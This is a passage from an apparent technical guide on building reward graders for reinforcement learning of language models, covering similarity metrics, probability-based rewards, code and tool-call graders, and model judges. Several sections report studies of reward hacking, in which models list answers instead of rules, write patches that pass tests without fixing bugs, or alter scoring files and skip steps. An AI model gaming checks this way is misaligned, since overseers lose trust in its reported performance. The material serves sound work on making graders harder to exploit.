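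Even the high precision of rules is in doubt for such answers. Aggarwal and colleagues asked people to settle 168 cases in which Math-Verify and the model o3 had disagreed. Math-Verify had accepted 93 of the answers, and only five of those were correct. Because the sample contained only disagreements, this isn't an error rate, but it shows that Math-Verify does accept wrong answers when the mathematics gets complicated. Parsing errors could be one cause. Hugging Face's old checker parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as "0", and a checker that parsed the reference answer the same way would accept any equation ending in "= 0".

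The policy can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, as it can with the three labels in the Copernicus example. If it picks at random in all eight rollouts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, with four options, and 57% with ten. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. If the question asks for an arbitrary integer, a blind guess will almost never succeed.

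Adding options is only a partial remedy, because a policy can also eliminate the implausible ones. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, trained on questions cut down to the correct option and one wrong one, then tested on ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% when the wrong option kept was the one it was least likely to choose, and 47.0% when it was the one it was most likely to choose, although a blind guess during training had a 50% chance of being right in both cases. Training on all ten options gave 50.1%, possibly in part because the format matched the test.

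Some developers avoid the problem by removing the options. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded multiple-choice questions or made them open-ended. Open-ended questions are harder to guess. On one set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3 scored 69% with the options and 57% without them. But open-ended answers are also harder to check with code, as happened with OpenAI's medical questions.

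## Scoring closeness to a reference text

Answer checkers are of little use when the reference answer is an explanation or a summary, because almost no good rollout will match it exactly. The cheapest alternative is to reward the rollout for how close it is to the reference. The string grader in the medical example did this with token-set similarity, and training stalled. But other teams have trained on equally crude measures and got results close to those from a learned judge. Whether this works seems to depend on the quality of the references and on how the policy's answers differ from one another.

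### Four measures

The lexical term in the third medical grader was based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The same formula works with whole words instead of characters:

edit similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

BLEU comes from machine translation and counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

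BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the answer. Without this penalty, a policy could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference. With several references, an n-gram counts if it occurs in any of them.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision P is the LCS divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall R is the LCS divided by the number of words in the reference:

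ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Embedding similarity doesn't compare words directly. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two texts' vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A related measure, BERTScore, compares vectors for the individual words of the two texts.

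### A false sentence that beats a true one

Suppose the reference is "customer data is encrypted before it is stored". One rollout is a faithful paraphrase, "the firm encrypts customer data before storing it". Another is the reference with one word inserted, "customer data is not encrypted before it is stored".

The false sentence has nine words, eight of them from the reference, so p₁ is 8/9. Six of its eight word pairs match, as do four of its seven triples and two of its six runs of four. The sentence is longer than the reference, so there is no penalty, and BLEU is (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4), or 0.60. The paraphrase shares four of its eight words, only one pair ("customer data") and no triples, so the product is zero. Most implementations avoid zeros by smoothing, for example by adding 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction.

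| Measure | True paraphrase | False copy with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity, in words | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Every measure in the table ranks the false sentence above the true one. If a GRPO group had four rollouts of each kind, each false one would get an advantage of +1 and each true one −1, whichever of these measures the grader used. A second reference with different wording would raise the true paraphrase's score but wouldn't lower the false copy's.

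Embeddings mostly solve the problem with the paraphrase, because "encrypts" and "is encrypted" get similar vectors, as do "storing" and "stored". They are less reliable on the false copy, which usually also scores high because it has the same topic and nearly the same words as the reference. A copy with the wrong date or dose usually scores high for the same reason. Whether the true sentence scores higher than the false one depends on the embedding model, so the model needs testing on pairs like this one. OpenAI offers cosine similarity only for evaluations, not as a training reward.

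### Training on BLEU

A policy doesn't see the reference, so it will rarely produce a copy with one word changed. What matters in training is whether the closer of two ordinary answers tends to be the better one. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested this on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers in which a user had picked a winner. They had other language models write the references. With five references, BLEU agreed with the user on 74.2% of pairs. Two learned reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices and need no reference, agreed on 76.7% and 77.6%. (The introduction gives the latter as 75.6%.)

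However, always picking the longer answer agrees with the user 65.1% of the time, so BLEU improves on this simple rule by only nine points. With a single reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, BLEU's agreement was 60.9%, which is worse than the rule's. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using BLEU against one reference as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same models with the smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward model and with supervised fine-tuning on the references. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

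| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU came within 2.4 points of the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly beat it on Llama. Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by four, so BLEU was providing a useful signal. Two annotators, both co-authors, compared 120 pairs of answers blind and rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better than or tied with the other in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

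The last row of the table, which appears only in an appendix, weakens the case for BLEU. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of updates did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about the same on Llama, and it requires no rollouts. If the references are good enough for BLEU, supervised fine-tuning on them is worth trying first.

Results with BLEU also depended on the choice of prompts. Chang and colleagues picked the prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after training on such prompts, 40.7 after training on random ones, and 33.4, below its untrained score, after training on prompts where its BLEU scores were already high.

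The choice of references mattered just as much. In the same smaller setting, references from an existing instruction dataset gave 45.3, a set of five references per prompt gave 44.2, and references from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34.6, which was practically no improvement. Length may partly explain Gemini's result, since its references averaged 670 tokens (words or pieces of words) while training capped the policy's answers at 512. Replacing BLEU with BERTScore, using five references, also gave 44.2, so comparing meanings was no better than counting matching words in this setting.

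### A small learned similarity model

Word overlap did much worse in another experiment. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on four different rewards. Two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model they had trained on 19,000 rated answers. It reads the reference and the answer and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, which a formula rescales to between 0 and 1. The fourth was a 3-billion-parameter reward model with no access to the reference. GPT-4 and four of the authors then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

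| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| 3B reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the larger model slightly lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. Its rating of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell more, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. The human raters saw little change in the larger model.

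GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed sharply about the reward model, because the policy trained with it had learned to write very long answers that only GPT-4 liked. PrefBERT did well with both, although its printed human rating of 3.36 must be wrong, because its ratings on the three datasets in the test were 3.5, 3.55 and 3.6. It is the best of the 3B models on either set of figures.

Differences in the starting models and references could explain why rewarding overlap worked for Chang and colleagues but not for Li and colleagues. Chang and colleagues used Qwen models that had not been through the developer's instruction training and often failed to follow the prompt, so even a crude reward for the form of a good answer helped. Li and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions. Some of their references were also casual Reddit answers, which they concede may be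 poor or factually wrong, and moving closer to a bad reference does not improve an answer.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

The policy itself can also supply a measure of closeness. In the method called VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced, the policy writes its reasoning and stops before the final answer. Code appends the reference answer, and the policy processes the whole text once to calculate how likely it was to write that answer:

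reward = P(reference answer | prompt, reasoning)

If exactly one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward is the same on average as exact match. Suppose the reference answer is "needs review" and, after a given piece of reasoning, the policy would write it 30% of the time. Exact match gives that reasoning a reward of 1 in 30% of rollouts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. This removes the randomness of sampling an answer, so the updates are less noisy.

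But VeriFree, like exact match, can give a low reward to correct reasoning when the answer is worded differently from the reference. If the reference answer is "180 minutes" and the reasoning ends with "so the journey takes 3 hours", the policy is unlikely to continue with "180 minutes". Zhou and colleagues tried adding equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset, which helped slightly. They used only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens, which leave less room for variation. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with a trained model grader.

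Longer references cause another problem. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unexpected word can make it very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five. RLPR uses the mean instead, which rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. It then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Using the product instead of the mean cut the model's score on TheoremQA, a science benchmark, from 55.4 to 33.5.

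Yu and colleagues also tested how well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones, using human labels for eight responses to each of 50 general-knowledge and science prompts. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect grader gives 1. Rules scored 0.61 and a trained model grader scored 0.69. Gupta and Joshi report a score of about 0.90 for RLPR's reward.

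That doesn't mean 90% of its rewards are right. For a grader that returns only 0 or 1, ROC-AUC is the average of its recall and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Rules that accept no wrong answers and only 22% of right ones would therefore score 0.61. A graded score also has an advantage on ROC-AUC because it produces fewer ties. The responses came from a model that had not been trained on this reward.

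The methods differed much less in benchmark scores after training than in ROC-AUC. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.6 with RLPR, 52.6 with rules and 52.0 with the model grader, up from 40.9 before training. Switching from rules to RLPR helped Llama-3.1-8B more, raising its score from 38.5 to 42.3.

RLPR still favours the wording of the reference. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword reference answers without changing their meaning, and checked 2,000 of the rewordings by hand. A policy trained with RLPR gave these rewordings less probability than one trained with their own method, which adds a bonus when the policy's answer is somewhat less probable than the reference. The method doesn't check that the two answers mean the same thing. They report an average gain over RLPR of 1.3 points for Qwen on six reasoning benchmarks, but only 0.1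 for Llama. Without one small set of competition problems, the Qwen gain shrinks to 0.2.

### When closeness is enough

Edit distance suits short answers with one conventional form, where a small difference is probably a typing error. OpenAI gives the example of extracting a person's name and email address, with fuzzy matching for the name and exact matching for the address. The address needs an exact match because one wrong character sends the message to someone else.

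For longer answers, BLEU or ROUGE-L can be a reasonable first signal if the references are good and the policy doesn't yet produce the right kind of answer. With several references, a valid paraphrase is less likely to score low, although five references did no better than one good reference in BLEUBERI's training runs. VeriFree and RLPR are options for short factual answers that vary too much for rules to grade, but they need the policy's token probabilities, which a grader that receives only text doesn't have.

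A simple test can rule out a bad measure before training. Someone who knows the task picks the better answer in each of a set of pairs sampled from the policy, and the test result is how often the measure agrees. If the measure does no better than always choosing the longer answer, it isn't worth training on. The sample should include some fluent answers with a wrong fact or a missing "not", because a measure can agree often overall and still fail on these.

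## Python graders for code, structured output and tool use

Similarity scores treat an answer as a sequence of words, but the task may require a working function, a record that another program will read, or a change to a database. A Python grader can run the function, parse the record or inspect the database, so it can score the result rather than the wording. Gupta and Joshi report that programs that test the policy's work tend to accept bad work, because they cover only the cases their programmers thought of. Answer checkers mostly make the opposite error and reject good answers. Accepting bad work does harm mainly when the policy can find one trick that works on many prompts.

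### What a program can check

| Check | Example | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schema (required fields and their types) | the record has a refund amount, and it is a number | accepts a valid record with the wrong amount |
| Numeric tolerance | the computed load is within 1% of the reference | accepts a right number from wrong working |
| Unit tests | a sorting function returns the right list for 20 inputs | accepts code that fails on other inputs |
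| Tool calls | the agent called the refund tool for order 1042 | rejects a valid route through another tool |
| Final state | the database shows one refund of $40 | ignores what the agent told the customer |

In OpenAI's service, a Python grader can read the policy's tool calls as well as its text. It runs in a sandbox for at most two minutes, with 2 GB of memory and no network access. If it crashes or returns anything other than a valid number, the rollout scores 0.

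That last rule can hide bugs, such as a crash whenever the policy writes "$40" instead of "40", so it makes sense to count crashes separately. Without network access, the grader also can't query a live database. To check what an agent did, it has to replay the tool calls on a small copy of the data.

### A grader for a refund agent

Suppose order 1042 contains a kettle for $40 and a toaster for $60. The kettle arrived broken, and the customer wants the money back for it. The agent should refund $40 for the kettle and change nothing else, and it must never edit the customer's card details. A grader for this task could look like this:

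```
grade(rollout, task):
    if rollout calls a forbidden tool:
        return 0

    database = fresh copy of task.starting_database
    replay rollout.tool_calls on database
    if database matches task.target_database:
        return 1

    call = first refund call in rollout
    if there is none:
        return 0
    return 0.5 × (number of correct arguments in call / 3)
```

The three arguments are the order, the item and the amount. All three of the following rollouts begin by looking up the order:

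1. The first refunds $40 for the kettle. The database matches the target, so it scores 1.
2. The second refunds $100 for the kettle. Two of the three arguments are right, so it scores 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33.
3. The third never calls the refund tool. It registers the kettle as returned, and the shop's system then issues the $40 refund automatically. The database ends up the same as in the first rollout, so it also scores 1.

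The "matches" check in the pseudocode has to ignore details such as timestamps and ID numbers, which may differ between the records that two correct rollouts create. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes training a voice agent with a grader that requires certain values in the final database and separately checks for changes to unrelated records. The developers also replay a reference solution for each task before training, and repair or discard the task if the solution doesn't produce the expected state.

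Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no rollout succeeds, but it can also reinforce a wrong action. Suppose seven rollouts ask a colleague for help and one wrongly refunds $100. The refund scores 0.33 and the others score 0, so the refund gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. For actions that are hard to undo, no credit may be better than partial credit. *StateAlign* (2026) describes a reward that is zero whenever the agent acts before it has the information it needs. *LOGIGEN* (2026) bases partial credit on how close the database is to the target and penalizes policy violations.

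### Checking the path or the outcome

The refund grader mostly checks the outcome. Many tool-use rewards instead compare the agent's calls with a reference list, which needs no simulated database and can give partial credit. *ToolRL* (2025) is a well-known example. According to *MATCH* (2026), it adds up separate scores for tool names, argument names and argument values, whereas the Tool-N1 system's reward is all or nothing.

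*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives a full formula of the additive kind:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × names + 0.5 × arguments − 0.1 × extra calls

Here "format" is 1 if the calls can be parsed (otherwise the whole reward is 0), "names" is the share of reference calls whose tool the agent used, and "arguments" is the average share of correct arguments in those matched calls. The reward can't fall below 0. Suppose the reference list for the kettle is a lookup followed by a $40 refund:

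| Rollout | Outcome grader | Path, partial credit | Path, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Refunds $100 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Registers a return, which refunds $40 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 |

With partial credit for the path, the $100 refund, which is an overpayment, scores higher than a correct refund by another route. If these three rollouts formed a GRPO group, the overpayment would get an advantage of −0.09 and the correct refund by the other route would get −1.18. Under the outcome grader, they would get −1.41 and +0.71.

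How a path reward divides credit also affects whether the policy calls a tool at all. On BFCL V3, a function-calling benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% with *ToolRL*'s original reward and 40.7% with a variant that divided credit differently. The largest drop, from 56% to 25%, was on prompts where no available tool fits and the model should make no call. Training data should therefore include such prompts. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* rewards them with 1 if the model makes no call and 0 if it makes any.

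Checking only the outcome can also miss failures. If the customer just asks where a parcel is, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The final database also doesn't show whether the agent read the details back and got explicit confirmation before it changed a record, which *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* checks. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines a path score and a state score in a weighted sum, then subtracts a penalty for long call sequences.

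Detailed checks can also show which call in a long rollout deserves the credit. *VICT* (2026) traces database edits, confirmations and forbidden updates back to individual calls. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, a model trained this way completed 56.6% of retail tasks and 45.1% of airline tasks, compared with 51.3% and 40.0% for a model trained with a rival method.

I would therefore start by grading the final state for any task that changes something, and add path checks only for steps the task requires.

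### When the code tests a stand-in for the goal

A deterministic grader can test something easier than its designer intended, even though persuasive wording can't sway its score. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, states which ones travel east, and asks for a rule that explains why, such as "trains with a red car go east". The code checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains passes without giving a rule.

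GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, passed 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles by such shortcuts and properly solved only 3%. The full GPT-5 used a shortcut on one of the hardest puzzles, and GPT-4o never did. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from none across the 1,000 puzzles at low effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Renaming the trains and testing the answer again exposes the shortcut, because a list of the old names no longer works, while a real rule still does. Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with each check. With the original check, the training reward and the reward under renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, only the training reward kept rising, and by step 500 the gap between them was 3.5 points out of 10. When the training grader renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero.

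Weak unit tests did much less damage in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version has about 105 per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the grader in five runs and the extended tests in another five. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but on held-out exercises the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

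So the weak tests inflated the score without making the model noticeably worse. About 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests were wrong. Many of the rest failed for reasons such as faulty extended tests.

The results probably differ because one trick works on every train puzzle, whereas each MBPP false positive is a bug specific to one exercise. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow during training. This may not hold for larger models or for runs longer than Zhang's 400 steps.

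On larger programming tasks, weak tests are common. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and each project's tests grade the policy's fix. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Gupta and Joshi give 28.5%, from an earlier version of the audit. In the newer version, Rajan compared each patch with the developers' own fix and found that on three tasks the model had reproduced that fix.

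These rates are for an attacker that sees the tests and part of the real fix. When Rajan withheld the fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may also be a valid alternative. A more relevant figure for training comes from 873 patches in a public training set that had all passed their tests. Models reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes.

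Adding tests can catch more bad patches, but the new tests can also reject correct ones. Of the tests that a language model wrote to block the bad patches, 61.9% failed on the developers' own fix. Rajan recommends running every new test on both the known good patch and the bad one. Asking a model to judge whether a test works is a poor substitute. Even among tests that had passed on the good patch, 16 of the 42 approvals that Rajan could check were wrong.

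### Agents that can reach the grader

An agent with access to files may not need a gap in the tests. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or searching logs, and recorded six kinds of exploit:

- finding answers in files left near the task
- altering the code or settings that determine the score
- skipping required steps
- exploiting loose parsing of the output
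- tailoring the work to the visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation

On standard tasks, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the same tasks, which took about twice as many tool calls to solve without an exploit, the range was 1.2% to 22.3%, so a low rate on the standard tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on harder ones.

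Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by protecting the scoring files, parsing output strictly, verifying each step, randomising intermediate results and limiting file access. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Prompting seems to achieve much less. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven newer agents took planted shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt stressing valid methods lowered that by only 6.2 points.

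Both benchmarks test finished models, and the rates could climb during training. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found no training studies of graders for agents.

### Fuzzing a grader

Fuzzing means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to small graders for mathematics, tool calls and code. The tool-call grader faced 500 wrong calls in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Ray started with a grader that checked only for the required fields and added one check at a time:

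| Checks so far | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| required fields are present | 87% |
| and the tool name is right | 75% |
| and the argument values are right | 37% |
| and there are no extra fields | 25% |
| and no field appears twice | 12% |
| and there is no text around the JSON | 0% |

Checking that a call is well formed isn't enough, but the percentages shouldn't be taken as rates for real policies. Ray lists eight kinds of error, and the results are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of each. If the test set was built that way, the drop from 75% to 37% means only that checking the values catches three of the eight kinds.

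The 500 calls also included no correct ones, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0% too. When Ray tested jsonschema, a widely used schema checker, it accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A useful test set needs good rollouts as well as bad ones.

Ray didn't train a language model, but tested how quickly a simple search could find the gaps by trying answers from a fixed pool, with only the reward as feedback. In 98 of 100 trials with the weak tool-call grader, the search needed at most two tries to find a wrong call that earned reward, but it never found one with the strict grader.

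### Training when the true reward is known

It's usually impossible to know the true reward of every rollout in training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where code can calculate it. A set of access rules allows or blocks an agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model being trained has to explain which features led to the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so code can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is higher for naming those features and lower for naming others.

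They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the true score and on several flawed graders, and recorded the true score throughout. Where the table gives two scores, each comes from a separate run.

| Training grader | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.731 |
| True score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| True score, but with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model picks out the named features | 0.865 |
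| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The grader in the last row was exploited because it had no penalty for naming irrelevant features. In one run it gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One late explanation named eight features when three were enough. The same padding spoiled OpenAI's medical experiment for the same reason, although here the grader was fixed code. The tool-call reward in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* guards against padding by cutting a call's argument score by 25% for each argument that isn't in the reference.

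The decision-only grader failed differently, because nearly every rollout had the right decision. The rewards within a group were therefore equal, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The grader with a missing rule did no clear harm, because it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

Arunkumar and colleagues had measured this kind of ranking before training. Given two explanations of different quality, the exploited grader ranked the worse one higher 21% of the time, and the decision-only grader did no better than chance. With an important rule missing, the error rate was only 4%. Graders that overrated explanations did more damage than graders that underrated them about as often.

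How much exploiting the grader lowers the true score is uncertain. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on the exploited grader always produced a lower true score than training on the true score itself. But the difference was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and in three runs it was within two standard errors of zero.

### What still needs a judgement of meaning

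Suppose a fourth rollout refunds the correct $40 but tells the customer that $100 is coming. The refund grader still gives it full marks. Code can catch some such errors. In *CRAB-Bench* (2026), a test of travel-booking agents, fixed rules check that the total in the agent's summary matches the bookings in the database. A similar rule could find "$100" in the refund message, but it would miss "you'll get everything back". It also couldn't reliably determine whether a customer who says "go on then" has agreed to a charge.

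Text that the agent writes into the database raises the same problem. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks such as changing a reservation by email, uses code to check whether the agent sent exactly one reply in the right thread. Language models judge whether the email asks for the intended change and whether the final message to the user is right. Their majority verdicts agreed with the final assessments in 97.5% of checks on database changes and 92% of checks on final messages. The message is harder for a judge to grade than the database, which is a good reason to let code decide whether the refund is correct and leave only the wording to the judge.

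## Model graders: judges, trained verifiers and rubrics

A model grader can detect that "you'll get everything back" promises the customer too much, which the refund grader's code could not. But its score depends on the model, its instructions and what it can compare the answer with. On questions with short reference answers, the best model graders agree with human labels about 95% of the time, while the same kinds of model reach about 80% at best without the reference answer. For open-ended tasks, a list of specific criteria can partly make up for not having one.

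### Four designs

| Design | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with a reference | instructions, question, answer, reference answer | a score or a verdict |
| Prompted judge without a reference | instructions, question, answer | a score or a verdict |
| Trained verifier | question, answer, reference answer | "correct" or "incorrect" |
| Rubric judge | question, answer, list of criteria | a verdict on each criterion, or one overall score |

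A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that grades answers by following written instructions. GPT-4.1 was the judge in the medical example, although it was not given the question. A judge that has a reference answer only has to decide whether two texts agree, but without one it has to work out the right answer itself, so it is least reliable on the questions it would get wrong.

A trained verifier is usually a small model that has learned only to decide whether an answer matches a reference. The xVerify models, for example, have between 0.5 billion and 9 billion parameters. A rubric judge checks an answer against criteria written in advance, often for that one question.

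### Reasoning first or answering directly

Some graders write out their reasoning before the verdict, and others give the verdict straight away. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on university-level questions in mathematics and science, with human labels for the answers. It limited the graders' output first to 8 tokens and then to about 4,000. All the graders saw the full answer and the reference.

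| Grader | Accuracy, 8 tokens | Accuracy, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I (trained) | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| xVerify-9B-C (trained) | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B (reasons first) | no valid verdict | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasons first) | no valid verdict | 84.7% |

The trained verifiers reply with a word or two, so a higher limit makes no difference to them. The smallest one came within 2.5 points of the best reasoning model while writing far less. However, every model got the prompt designed for xVerify, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. That might explain why Qwen3-32B did worse than the smaller Qwen3 model.

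Graders with similar accuracy can make different errors. The eight-billion-parameter xVerify model accepted 85% of the correct answers, compared with 94% for Qwen3-14B. The published accuracies imply that the xVerify model also accepted about 5% of the wrong answers, and Qwen3-14B about 12%. In mathematics, the xVerify model rejected 44% of the correct answers, a higher share than the rule-based checkers rejected in tests by Huang and colleagues, though those tests used different questions.

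Reasoning can also make a grader less repeatable. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) lists the settings for several small graders. Two of them reason before giving a verdict and choose their words partly at random, so they can grade the same answer differently each time. The graders that give a verdict without reasoning first always choose the most likely word.

### One call to a score model grader

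In OpenAI's service, a single score takes four steps:

1. The service fills in a template. The designer's instructions contain placeholders for the reference answer and the policy's answer, and the service replaces them with the actual texts.
2. It sends the result to the grading model and asks for a reply with two fields. The "steps" field holds the reasoning, with a description and a conclusion for each step. The "result" field holds the number.
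3. It clips the number to the range that the designer set. If the range is 0 to 1, a result of 1.2 becomes 1.
4. If the result isn't a number, the score is 0.

The last two steps can cause trouble when the grader uses negative scores. OpenAI suggests that a designer might tell the grader to return −1 if the answer fails some condition. With a range of 0 to 1, clipping turns that −1 into 0, the same score as any other bad answer. If the range is −1 to 1, an unreadable reply from the grader scores 0, so an answer that deserved −1 can end up with a higher score.

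The order of the two fields may also matter. OpenAI's documentation lists the result before the steps. A language model writes from left to right, so if the grader fills in the fields in that order, the reasoning comes too late to influence the score. Anyone building their own grader can avoid this by putting the reasoning first.

### Writing the instructions

OpenAI's sample instructions give 1 if the answer and the reference are "exact matches", 0.5 if they are "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 otherwise. Under these rules, a perfect paraphrase could get 0.5, and so could a copy of the reference with "not" inserted. Instructions for the explanation in the Copernicus example could be more specific:

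```
1.0  Says the document does not confirm encryption in transit,
     and every other claim is in the document.
0.5  Assumes encryption in transit without confirmation,
     but invents nothing else.
0.0  Invents a fact about the firm, or explains nothing.
```

Extra content: true extra details do not raise the score.
One invented fact makes the score 0.0, however good the rest is.
If the answer gives two conclusions, grade the worse one.
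```

Each level describes something the grader can check for in the answer, and no answer fits two levels. The third medical grader's instructions broke this rule in how they treated the word "acute".

OpenAI recommends a score that changes gradually as answers improve, but finer scores help only if the grader can distinguish the levels. If it can't, some of the differences in score will be random, and GRPO can magnify them. A handful of levels, each with a description, is a reasonable compromise.

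The instructions should also include scored examples, and OpenAI suggests great, fair and poor ones. The most useful are probably pairs that differ in one respect, such as the same explanation with and without the invented data breach, because they show the grader which difference should change the score.

Neither of the medical model graders had a rule about extra content, and the policy padded its answers under both. The xVerify prompt covers one version of this problem, answers that contain several results. The verifier has to check whether later results correct earlier ones, then compare the final one with the reference. This works for a policy that revises its answer while reasoning, but less well for one that lists every plausible treatment in no meaningful order.

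### How accurate are model graders?

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a different benchmark with the same name. Its standard set has 1,000 questions, each with one answer that people judged correct and one they judged wrong. Its hard set has 1,000 answers on which five language models had split three to two. All the graders in the table except Math-Verify are language models, and all of them saw the reference answer.

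| Grader | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
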